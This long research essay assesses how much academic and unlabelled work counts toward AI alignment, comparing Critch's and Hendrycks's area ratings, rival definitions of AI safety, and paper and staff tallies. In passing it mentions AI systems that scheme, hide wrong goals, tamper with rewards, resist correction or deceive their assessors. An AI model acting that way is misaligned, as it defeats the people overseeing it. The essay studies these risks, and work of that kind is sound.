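Kovařík, who studies alignment and game theory, considered lack of motive the main potential argument against the usefulness of academia. He worried about "Goodharting", or pursuing a measure of success at the expense of its purpose. His example was embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, which someone could work on without knowing that AI might pose an existential risk. He put the resulting loss of value at 10% to 98%, so that person could be worth anywhere from 0.9 to 0.02 of a dedicated researcher. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 45, which mostly shows how uncertain he was.

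An obvious reply is to judge research by its technical content, and for a finished paper this is surely right. Two papers with the same text are equally useful whatever their authors hoped to achieve, and some work by people with no interest in existential risk may be more relevant to it than work by people who care a great deal about it.

Motive is more useful for predicting what someone will do next than for judging finished work. Suppose two students each find that an agent has raised its score by exploiting a bug in a simulator. One wants a working agent, so she fixes the bug and moves on. The other is worried about misaligned AI and spends a year studying why the agent found the exploit. A funder choosing between them beforehand should consider their motives. But someone tallying last year's papers can already see which questions the students pursued, so marking a paper down for motive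 as well would penalize the same defect twice.

Strong motives can also distort research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. According to the paper, people worried about powerful AI may be prone to over-interpret apparent signs of rogue behaviour. The paper draws a parallel with failures in research on ape language fifty years ago, but still calls for scheming to be taken seriously. If this is right, some work labelled as safety research should also count for less, and outsiders with no stake in the conclusion might be useful for checking it.

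Kovařík thought that a large motive discount would be a reason to persuade academics rather than ignore them, because the gains could be huge. If lack of motive removes 98% of the value of an academic's work, an academic who acquires it becomes fifty times as useful. Persuading 20 of the illustrative 855 would add the equivalent of 19.6 dedicated researchers, more than the 16.7 that the other 835 contribute together. If the loss is only 10%, persuasion adds very little because most of the value is already there. The calculation assumes that motive explains the whole discount, but an academic who becomes worried about AI may still lack the right skills or have a grant that pays for something else.

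Funding may change how research is labelled without changing the research itself. Steven Byrnes, commenting on PabloAMC's post, suspected that a university given an endowed chair in AGI safety would let its professors carry on as before and "shoehorn" the term into press releases and CVs. He had fewer doubts about funding a specific project under a specific professor, because a donor can compare it with projects elsewhere. If he is right about endowed chairs, a count based on institutional labels would include the chair's work in full, even though the research hadn't changed.

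Academics do seem easier to interest in alignment than they were. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter, but she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. This is some evidence that alignment is becoming one of the field's main interests, although much of the resulting work will carry a safety label, so tallies will include it.

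### What universities reward

Even academics who care about alignment need publications. Skade argued in his comments on PabloAMC's post that this pushes them towards work they can do with current systems and subproblems they can finish quickly, at the expense of understanding the central difficulties. He granted that universities might solve alignment in 100 years, but thought a solution was needed in 10.

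PabloAMC's post counts experienced academics as an advantage because they can train juniors. But Shlegeris thought that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. PabloAMC replied that the disagreement might depend on how far general skill in AI research carries over to alignment. Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, expected graduate students at universities to get better mentoring on average than they would at nonprofits, but to spend most of their time on irrelevant problems.

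Universities also have trouble keeping up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Transformer also reported that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research group FAR.AI, said that academic computer science isn't organised to support work on that scale. These are good reasons to expect little from universities on problems that appear only in the largest models, but they matter much less for theory or for experiments on small models.

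PabloAMC thought Skade was exaggerating. Academics ask for well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and a field that can hardly measure its progress might benefit from some of that discipline, even if that led to a little Goodharting. Sevilla proposed that the existing safety community define problems and benchmarks and leave most of the solving to academics. His model was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that gave computer vision researchers a common test.

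Lukas Gloor cautioned that a simplified problem may no longer be the one that matters, so academics could solve it without making progress on alignment. He suspected that anyone who could simplify alignment without losing the hard part might already have done most of the work. He still thought this plan was worth trying, and it would take fairly few resources to find out how much of the discount comes from badly stated problems rather than from universities themselves.

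The comparison also has to account for the incentives of dedicated researchers, many of whom now work for AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers there for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Such pressures may reduce the value of a dedicated researcher's work, which is counted as one full unit in these calculations, but they don't make universities any better at alignment.

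### Discoveries by people with other aims

Shlegeris's objection is most persuasive when people already know what the problem is and can work on it directly. One commenter on the essay thought progress on fundamental questions, especially mathematical or philosophical ones, was more likely to come by luck from academics who were free to follow their interests and knew the right things. The commenter expected focused work to be more useful later, inside a large project to build AGI, where only the engineers involved would understand what safety required. For comparison, the commenter pointed to the Wright brothers, who could have said little about making a modern jet safe.

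On this view, how much to discount work aimed elsewhere depends on the stage of the research. A mathematician with no interest in AI might contribute as much to the foundations of alignment as a dedicated researcher, but later be no help in checking whether a particular model is hiding its goals. Shlegeris claimed only that unfocused research would fail on "some of the core problems", so he could accept much of this view. He would still disagree with its proponents about how much dedicated researchers can usefully do before anyone knows how AGI will work.

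The essay leaves open how often scientists solve a problem by accident. Solutions that relied on apparently unrelated earlier work are easy to find, but they don't give a rate, because nobody lists the research that was never useful for anything else. A theorem may turn out to be essential to alignment while the next thousand contribute nothing.

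## The case for judging each research area separately

Shlegeris and *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* apply different discounts to unlabelled work, but both treat it as a single mass. That is a poor approximation if some research areas are far more useful than others. Critch (2020) scored ten existing areas separately in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, and whether an area had a safety label was a poor guide to its score.

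### Ten areas and their scores

Critch scored each area out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness depends on whether the things people are likely to build with the research would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He assumed that anyone could use the results, so an area scores lower if companies would mostly use it in risky ways. Educational value is what a researcher worried about extinction would learn by working in the area. Neglect is the gap between the technical progress so far and the progress he thinks is needed, so an area can attract excitement and still be neglected.

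| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is reliability on data that differs from the training data, and interpretability overlaps heavily with explainability. Preference learning teaches an AI system what people want, for example by asking them to choose between two of its attempts at a task. It is close to the core of alignment, and Critch's examples include papers by Christiano and Amodei, but it ties for his lowest score. Critch gives fairness a 6, although he says that most people who work on it don't have existential safety in mind.

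The lack of a label doesn't predict a high score either, since robustness also gets 1. The scores follow the number of people involved more closely. Critch sorted the areas by the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems that each applies to. For helpfulness, the three areas that need no people average 2, the four that involve one person and one system average 4.75, and the three that involve several people average 7. Those last three are fairness, accountability (making it easier to hold institutions responsible for what their systems do) and computational social choice (algorithms for making group decisions).

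This pattern reflects Critch's worry about many institutions running many systems. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he added that people usually think of safety as preventing sudden accidents, like a car crash, but that this kind of harm could build up over several years. The principles that prevent it are usually called ethics.

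Critch's scores are subjective, and he assigned them with almost no deference to other researchers. They rate how much each area helps with existential safety rather than alignment. He accepts that preference learning helps with alignment, so it would presumably rank near the top if the scores were for alignment.

The scores also aren't ratios. If they were, one fairness paper would be worth six on preference learning, and some unlabelled work would deserve more credit than labelled work, not less. An area with a low score can also have a large potential benefit and pose a large danger. Agent foundations, the theory of how agents make decisions, scores only 3. Critch thinks it could be extremely helpful if people apply it to ethical problems, but that it could also help someone build a powerful system that threatens humanity.

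### How research could lead to regulation

Critch thinks present-day research can help existential safety mainly by preparing for what he calls governance demands. These are social and political pressures on companies to make sure AI has or avoids some effect on society. People might demand that AI be fair, or that it not cause human extinction.

Suppose people want banks to show that their lending models don't discriminate. If a workable method is ten years of research away, the banks can reply that nobody could comply. Once researchers publish a method, that excuse is much weaker, and a legislature can reasonably require banks to use it. The first bank to comply weakens the excuse further. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their methods are, because the process depends on people trusting claims about what is feasible.

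He sees fairness and interpretability research as meeting existing demands, and he thinks each success makes AI regulation in general seem more workable. Interpretability also has more direct uses. Developers who can follow a system's reasoning are less likely to misjudge it, and rival countries might find it easier to agree on a treaty if they could understand each other's systems.

Missing technology may not be what holds regulation back. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that makers of such equipment must document every step of development and quality assurance. Regulators can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on developers of powerful AI without any new research, so Holtman ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. His argument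 is persuasive for record-keeping but less so for a demand like the one in the lending example, because an auditor can't check a model for discrimination without a way to measure it.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that Critch seemed to treat public demands as good by default. Established companies often influence their regulators, who may then be lenient with them and strict with new competitors. Other rules come from people who know little about what they regulate. Filan thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help existential safety, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. But he wanted researchers to work only on demands that are in fact legitimate.

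Critch agreed with that conclusion. He still valued Europe's data-protection law, whatever the flaws in its details, because it started governments deciding what technology companies may do with data. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it means the value of a fairness method depends on which demand it helps to meet, and a score for the whole area can't reflect that.

### Does robustness research make products safer?

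Critch's low score for robustness depends on the assumption that companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough. Suppose the threshold is 7 on some scale. Robustness research might help a product reach 7 a year sooner, but customers would get the same reliability either way, and society would have a year less to prepare.

Christiano replied that companies probably weigh several qualities together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases its product when reliability plus speed reaches 10. If reliability is 5, speed must also be 5. If researchers raise reliability to 7, the company can release the product at a speed of 3, and customers get a slower but safer product.

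They would probably also get it sooner. If speed improves by one point a year, it reaches 3 two years before it reaches 5. So even under Christiano's rule, robustness research can improve safety at release while leaving less time to prepare. Whether the research does good overall depends on how valuable those two years would have been.

Critch answered that he thought it roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions about real products, because it matters so much there. He thought contributing to robustness research had little direct value for humanity's long-term future, but he didn't want people to avoid it for fear of speeding up AI.

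Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on how companies decide. Critch's rule seems to fit products that have to pass a fixed test, such as medical devices. Christiano's seems to fit consumer software better, since companies often release it with known faults if it works well enough in other ways. The threshold for passing a test may also change. If researchers show that much higher reliability is possible, the public can demand it. By Critch's own account of governance demands, this would make robustness research more helpful than 1 out of 10.

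Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in the comments. People usually express a demand in vague terms, such as "AI systems should be fair". To meet it, developers have to work out which behaviour satisfies it, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in unfamiliar situations. The training step resembles preference learning and the last step is robustness, the two areas Critch scored lowest. Shah expected this combination to work within a decade for some demands, such as that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

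### Alignment research and release dates

Critch applies the same reasoning to alignment. He argues that progress on it hastens the release of powerful systems, leaving less time for countries to agree on treaties. Christiano found this hard to follow. He thought that giving developers better control over what their systems are trying to do directly reduces the risk, because it makes those systems less likely to do things that nobody wants.

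A commenter called Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if alignment were so easy that any product that passed a company's internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits was also safe enough not to end the world. Nisan doubted that it was that easy, and thought alignment would need special effort because the market might not provide it. This doubt exposes a limit to the argument from release dates, because a company can hold back a product only for faults it can detect. Fixing a wrong goal that the review would miss makes a system safer without bringing its release forward.

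Critch ranks alignment low mainly because he fears that giving everyone an obedient AI system could intensify competition and political instability. In a reply, he said that the largest share of his probability of existential catastrophe came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

Shah liked the post as a guide to technical work on governance, but he disagreed with this ranking of risks. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from systems trying to do the wrong thing at about 10%, assuming no special effort by people concerned with the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to avoid such failures, so he and Critch may have agreed about those incentives. But Shah was much more optimistic than Critch that governments and other institutions would cope. Someone who shares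 Shah's view of the risks should move preference learning up Critch's table and fairness down, even if they accept everything Critch says about the research itself.

### Uncertainty and formal methods

Critch's ten areas don't list uncertainty or formal methods separately, but Critch and Krueger (2020) discussed both in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, among 29 research directions that they deliberately didn't rank. They didn't require a direction to be relevant to AI safety or ethics, and they expected people to pursue many of the 29 for unrelated reasons.

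One proposed use of uncertainty research is to ask a well-calibrated system, before deploying another system, how likely the other is to be aligned. Formal methods matter because some tests are too dangerous to run. Nobody should deploy a system to find out whether it would overthrow human society, just as engineers don't rely on trial and error alone to learn whether a bridge will stand.

Critch and Krueger also describe how each direction could do harm. Better calibration might speed up AI development but then fail in the most powerful systems, if those systems could plan to deceive the people assessing them. If developers have every formal check in advance, they may fix only the faults those checks detect. For very high-stakes systems, Critch and Krueger therefore recommend withholding some checks until the final decision about deployment.

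The benefits of research are separate from the benefits of deployment. Learning how one person can safely delegate to one AI system helps researchers understand harder cases with many people and many systems. But companies may sell products based on the simpler result before anyone has solved the harder cases. A paper can therefore be useful as knowledge but harmful as the basis for a product, so it is difficult to give it a single weight in a tally.

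### A different set of ratings

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, also judged areas one at a time but reached different conclusions. In 2021 he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They wrote it for academics and thought many of them would not be receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

Hendrycks later co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which covers many of the same areas but not fairness. It explains how each area bears on existential risk and rates its importance, neglectedness and tractability from one to three.

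| Area | Critch: helpfulness | Hendrycks: importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 1/10, within out-of-distribution robustness | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Resisting deliberate manipulation | No separate score | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Uncertainty | No separate score | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Interpretability or transparency | 8/10 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Critch and Hendrycks agree that interpretability matters but disagree widely about how much research on unfamiliar inputs matters. They are judging some of the same work, since Critch's reading list for robustness includes a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel on detecting such inputs. Critch lists it for its educational value. Hendrycks thinks such detectors could reveal a rogue AI system while it is still doing small-scale harm, or stop an agent from taking an unprecedented action. He also reports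 the objection that a detector may identify a dangerous system too late for anyone to stop it.

For each research area, Hendrycks asks to what extent progress would make AI systems more capable in general. Much of the work on uncertainty does well on this test because many methods correct a model's stated confidence without making its answers more accurate. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika discuss the balance between safety and capabilities at more length in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

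Calibration research could still fare badly by Critch's reasoning. Suppose that a hospital refuses to buy a diagnostic model because its confidence levels are unreliable. A method that corrects them would remove the obstacle to the sale without making the model any better at diagnosis. Critch would see an earlier release, even though Hendrycks would see almost no effect on capabilities.

Both researchers have doubts about preference learning, an area close to the core of alignment, though they have very different priorities and doubt it for different reasons. Hendrycks points out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences about tasks also tends to make it more capable. He would rather teach models about values such as wellbeing and impartiality, which he expects to remain relevant even if the world changes drastically.

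### The forecasts for 2030

Critch expected preference learning's neglect score to fall to 0 by 2030 because companies needed the technique for their products. More than halfway to that date, his forecast looks right so far, as preference learning has become a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

His forecast for interpretability is harder to assess. He predicted that neglect would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, so a steady decline would put it at about 3.6 in late 2026. He expected companies to invest in interpretability because opaque systems would slow down their own engineers. Paper counts by topic can show whether more people have joined the area, but they don't show how much progress it has made, which is what his measure is about.

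A research area can be well funded and still make little progress. Hendrycks gave transparency the lowest rating for neglectedness because it had ample funding and a large community. He also gave it the lowest rating for tractability, because researchers had repeatedly missed their own goals, such as using transparency tools to find a function that someone else had hidden in a model. By Critch's definition, such an area would still be neglected. Hendrycks's assessment is several years old, and the field may have done better since.

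The same problem affects Critch's forecast that the neglect score for robustness will fall to 1. Critch relied on commercial incentives, which were strong. But demand from companies is good evidence that they will pay for research and weaker evidence that the research will succeed. Hendrycks reported that Tesla had used petabytes of data to make its systems more robust without solving the problem. At the time, no model could match human robustness to manipulated inputs, even on a simple collection of handwritten digits.

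Area scores also hide large differences between projects. Critch considered fairness reasonably well covered by 2020, but thought fairness research aimed at society-wide safety was still quite neglected. Hendrycks found many people working on calibration but very few studying how it holds up against an adversary. The only paper Critch listed under robustness as highly valuable for existential safety was a 2018 article by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations. It had eight citations when Critch wrote, and Critch admitted it wasn't really about out-of-distribution robustness.

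## How the definition of safety changes the tally

Critch and Hendrycks both rated research by how far it would reduce the risk of extinction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the size of a harm shouldn't decide whether research on it belongs to the field. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. This includes research on biased lending models and AI-assisted terrorism. The hypothetical X-ray paper would also count, because the students wanted to prevent misdiagnoses.

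Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that they don't act on it. Philosophers distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word, and the two seem to differ here. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with harmful consequences of any kind and then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors defined machine-learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini take to mean catastrophic ones.

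They use conceptual engineering, which here means asking which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, whatever people now mean by the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's standard topics belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm from AI. They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower rivals. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and managing hazards in things that people build.

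Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both rival definitions of safety leave out research that plainly belongs. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to harms of any size. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Catastrophic Conception would put these problems in different fields and hide their common cause. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, although that question has been central to the field.

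To judge how each definition affects harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organised around each definition. The two communities with narrow definitions automatically give low priority to some projects that would reduce harm and leave some useful experts out of policy discussions. Suppose two teams run the same experiments on a current model, but only one explains how the results might apply to more advanced systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that team's members will usually be people who already accepted the catastrophic framing, and they call this gatekeeping.

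This is a good argument against sorting finished papers by how their authors frame them. But the Safety Conception also depends on aims. If one team improves a model's robustness to prevent car crashes and another does so to win a benchmark competition, only the first team's project counts as safety research, even if the methods are identical. A tally based on the Safety Conception would therefore still omit some unlabelled work that might help with alignment.

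Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would also omit some research on explainability and fairness. They say it doesn't cover every ethical question about AI. For example, helping a rejected loan applicant understand and challenge the decision may serve justice without making future decisions less harmful. Research on who may legitimately hold power over AI systems also falls outside the definition unless it aims to reduce harm.

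They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

### Too coarse for choosing a project

A definition may work well for organising conferences but be too coarse for choosing what to work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 researchers qualify under the Safety Conception and that 100 of them study AI systems that hide a wrong goal. A newcomer to that topic adds 0.01% to the whole field but 1% to the effort on hidden goals. Someone who judged the topic by the broad count would think it a hundred times less neglected than it is.

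A foundation choosing between AI safety and climate change can still use the broad count, as long as it judges the stakes by the same broad definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the related worry that catastrophic risks would receive less attention under their definition. They reply that research on those risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other research, though they suspect it doesn't.

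This reply depends on judging how much harm each project is likely to prevent, which is hard. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison, the community with the broad definition ranks projects this way. Any community that could do so would do well, but adopting a definition doesn't give funders that ability. They might instead favour work on harms they can already measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, so funders seem in real danger of overlooking research on systems that don't exist yet.

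Critch keeps existential safety separate, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Their argument is weaker against counting existential-risk work separately, because a donor can do that without founding journals or excluding anyone from a conference.

### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for a broad definition, drawing on published research. They worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons. They also think it leads people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures.

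The review began with a search of two large databases of academic publications in November 2023. To match, a paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a mention of some stage of a system's life, such as training or operation. The search found 2,666 papers, and a citation search starting from 11 influential works added 117 more. The review then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to a narrow domain. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the original set.

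The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail because of mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call undesirable behaviour. It included theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and a few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety research extends older work on the safety of technologies such as aircraft and nuclear power, and that the public's association of the field with extinction is misleading.

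The search probably produced some of this pattern, because searching for "robust" favors papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and included preprints only through the citation search, as they acknowledge. The review is good evidence that a substantial academic literature on safety has little to do with extinction, but weak evidence of that literature's share of safety research.

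It is also a poor measure of how much unlabelled work exists, because the screening excluded papers without a safety motivation. The X-ray paper might have met the motivation requirement but then failed for being too specific to medicine.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh next compared safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that includes much of the research on fairness. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they collected the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences and covered every year since 2018. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so 383 of the 1,780 safety papers came from the earlier review and 1,397 from the publications of about 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

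One author assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies from separate lists for safety and ethics. In one round the annotator could choose from both lists, so a safety paper given a category from the ethics list indicated overlap. Seven kinds of risk were prominent in both fields, including poor explainability, distribution shift, unreliable benchmarks and malicious use.

However, researchers in the two fields often study the same topic for different reasons. When the data change, safety researchers mostly study the loss of performance, while ethics researchers often ask whether the system still treats groups fairly. Ethics researchers want explanations partly so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Some methods are used almost entirely in one field. Safety researchers almost never involve affected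 members of the public in their studies, and the ethics papers contained no work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to convert each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two fields were in each year. The abstracts have become more similar, mainly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which would make the abstracts somewhat more similar even if nobody had changed topic.

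Most of the ethics papers have no safety label, so the overlap supports the view that unlabelled research addresses some of the same problems as alignment research. It doesn't show how much one field's results help the other. A method that keeps a lending model fair when the economy changes might be useless for an agent that behaves well only while people are watching, although both problems involve a difference between training and use. The study also can't show how large the fields are, because its nearly equal paper counts depend on which conferences and organisations the authors chose.

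### A broad definition in numbers

The Georgetown analysts at ETO had to define "AI safety" before they could count research on it. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, they chose the broader meaning, which some people in the field were criticising and others were praising at the time.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. It lists alignment with human values alongside robustness, explainability and bias. ETO made the definition broad on purpose, to cover many plausible views of the field. It warns that readers with a more specific concern may be looking at figures for a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

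Even so, the definition leaves out several things that the Safety Conception would include. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments. Research agendas usually don't count either, so Critch and Krueger's survey of 29 research directions would probably be excluded. An article is also less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem. If alignment researchers haven't yet agreed on their basic questions, this rule could exclude some of their most useful papers, while the count still includes thousands on image classifiers.

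ETO's classifier also sometimes marks irrelevant articles as safety research. When building it, ETO kept an automatic rule only if at least 74% of the rule's labels were correct.

ETO's count of AI safety articles has grown with each edition. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. Its notable clusters included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and detecting unfamiliar inputs, so much of the count was probably mainstream academic work. The next edition estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research by ETO's estimate.

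ETO's current pages, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. The pages also list 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese affiliation, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies about 1.8 million overall. Safety's share of AI research would then be about 3%.

Some of the rise from 2% to 3% seems to come from changes to the underlying database rather than growth. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions changes to the database's records of authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields, among others. The earlier edition attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, to American organisations. The new figure is lower, even though it covers a period one year later and American output was rising.

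### A narrower definition

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* defined safety differently. It used a language model to sort 55,794 papers, accepted between 2019 and 2026 at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most advanced models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which included everything else. It reported 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which was still to come.

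The narrower definition gives a larger share than ETO's 2% largely because the conference count includes 2025 and 2026, when safety papers were far more common. From 2019 to 2024, safety papers made up 1.9% of the conference papers, compared with about 3% in ETO's current figures. The denominators also differ, because ETO includes AI research of every kind, about a tenth of which applies AI to medicine, whereas these three conferences mostly publish work on machine learning itself.

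The conference project published its data, but its report gives no totals for the reliability and fairness classes. If only one in 23 of the 53,466 papers outside the safety class belonged to those two classes, counting them as safety papers would double safety's share. If one in ten did, the share would be about 14%.

The classification also splits some research areas. Explainability belongs to a neighbouring class, yet interpretability is the largest topic in the safety class, with 657 papers. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs altered to cause errors, accounts for another 298. Together the two topics make up 41% of the safety papers. The project's report describes the line between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy, and a slightly different instruction to the language model might have moved hundreds of papers into or out of the safety class.

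Someone who worries only about hidden wrong goals would find far fewer relevant papers. The project assigned 34 to scheming and deception, 9 to control (methods for limiting the damage a misaligned system could do) and 5 to model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). That is 48 papers out of 55,794, or fewer than one in a thousand. The true number is probably higher, because the project gave each paper only one topic, so an interpretability paper about deception might be listed under interpretability. Much of this research also appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which the project didn't count.

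The project didn't score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because language models had proved poor at judging it and even people could disagree. A language model can count papers by topic fairly easily, but someone still has to decide how much to discount the less relevant ones.

### Who is behind the papers

The same project searched for links to safety organisations and funders by comparing a list of names with the papers' opening pages and acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or only a passing mention. The search found a connection in only 150 of 954 papers from 2026 (16%), compared with roughly a third of the papers from earlier years. The figure was 5 of 9 papers for 2019 and about 600 of 2,300 across all years.

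The 16% is a lower bound because the search covered only listed organisations, first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements. Correcting for the estimated tenth of affiliations that the search missed raises the share only to about 17%. Another 45 safety papers from that year could not be retrieved because their titles had changed. Even if all of them had a connection, the share would be only about 21%. Organisations missing from the list are harder to allow for, but there would have to be very many of them to account for most of the remaining papers.

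*How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. This seems right for conference papers. But some of the 804 papers with no known connection to those organisations are labelled. A professor with a government grant may describe her paper as AI safety research, which makes it labelled work. The language model chose these papers because their abstracts were about misalignment or the risks of advanced models, so many of them are probably labelled. The result is therefore stronger evidence that labelled work has spread beyond the organisations included in headcounts than that those headcounts omit a large amount of unlabelled work.

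### Counting people

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff at the organisations he could find that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, along with those doing governance and advocacy. For 2022, he had estimated 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work. One reader thought the 2025 analysis had missed dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work. McAleese replied that he hadn't come across the ones the reader named and would add them.

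| Count | Unit and period | What qualifies | Are explainability and bias included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier edition | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | A classifier's match with a broad written definition | Yes | About 45,000 (about 2% of AI research) |
| ETO, current pages | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | The same definition | Yes | About 56,000 (about 3%), calculated from national shares |
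| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 review | Mainly peer-reviewed papers, up to November 2023 | Search terms, a stated safety motivation and general application | Only with a safety motivation | 383 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | A language model's reading of title and abstract | No, apart from interpretability | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| The same project's check of organisations | 954 of the safety papers from 2026 | A link to a listed organisation or funder | No, apart from interpretability | 150 (16%) |
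| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time equivalents, 2022 | Work at an organisation that focuses on AGI safety or contributes significantly to it | Depends on the employer | 400 |

Ranking these results by size would not show how much each definition leaves out, because the results cover different lengths of time and count different things. The conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so their papers are a fraction of what researchers wrote. McAleese counts people, including policy advisers at safety organisations who may never submit a conference paper. An academic who publishes on robustness every year can add several articles to ETO's total without appearing in McAleese's count.

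Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers requires several guesses. The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. If each paper had five authors and the average author contributed to two papers, 1,860 people wrote them. They would amount to 930 full-time researchers if they spent half their time on safety, but only 186 if they spent a tenth. These rates are invented, and real ones would differ between a theorist who works alone and a company team with thirty names on a paper. Adding the result to McAleese's headcount would also count some people twice, because some of the authors work at organisations that McAleese included.

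The field's measured growth also depends on whether one counts staff or papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of staff at dedicated organisations grew about two and a half times, from 400 to roughly a thousand, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The growth of the conferences explains only part of the increase in safety papers, since the total number of accepted papers grew only about two and a half times. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the growth in staff would lower the neglectedness score by about 0.8 points and the growth in papers by about 2.4.

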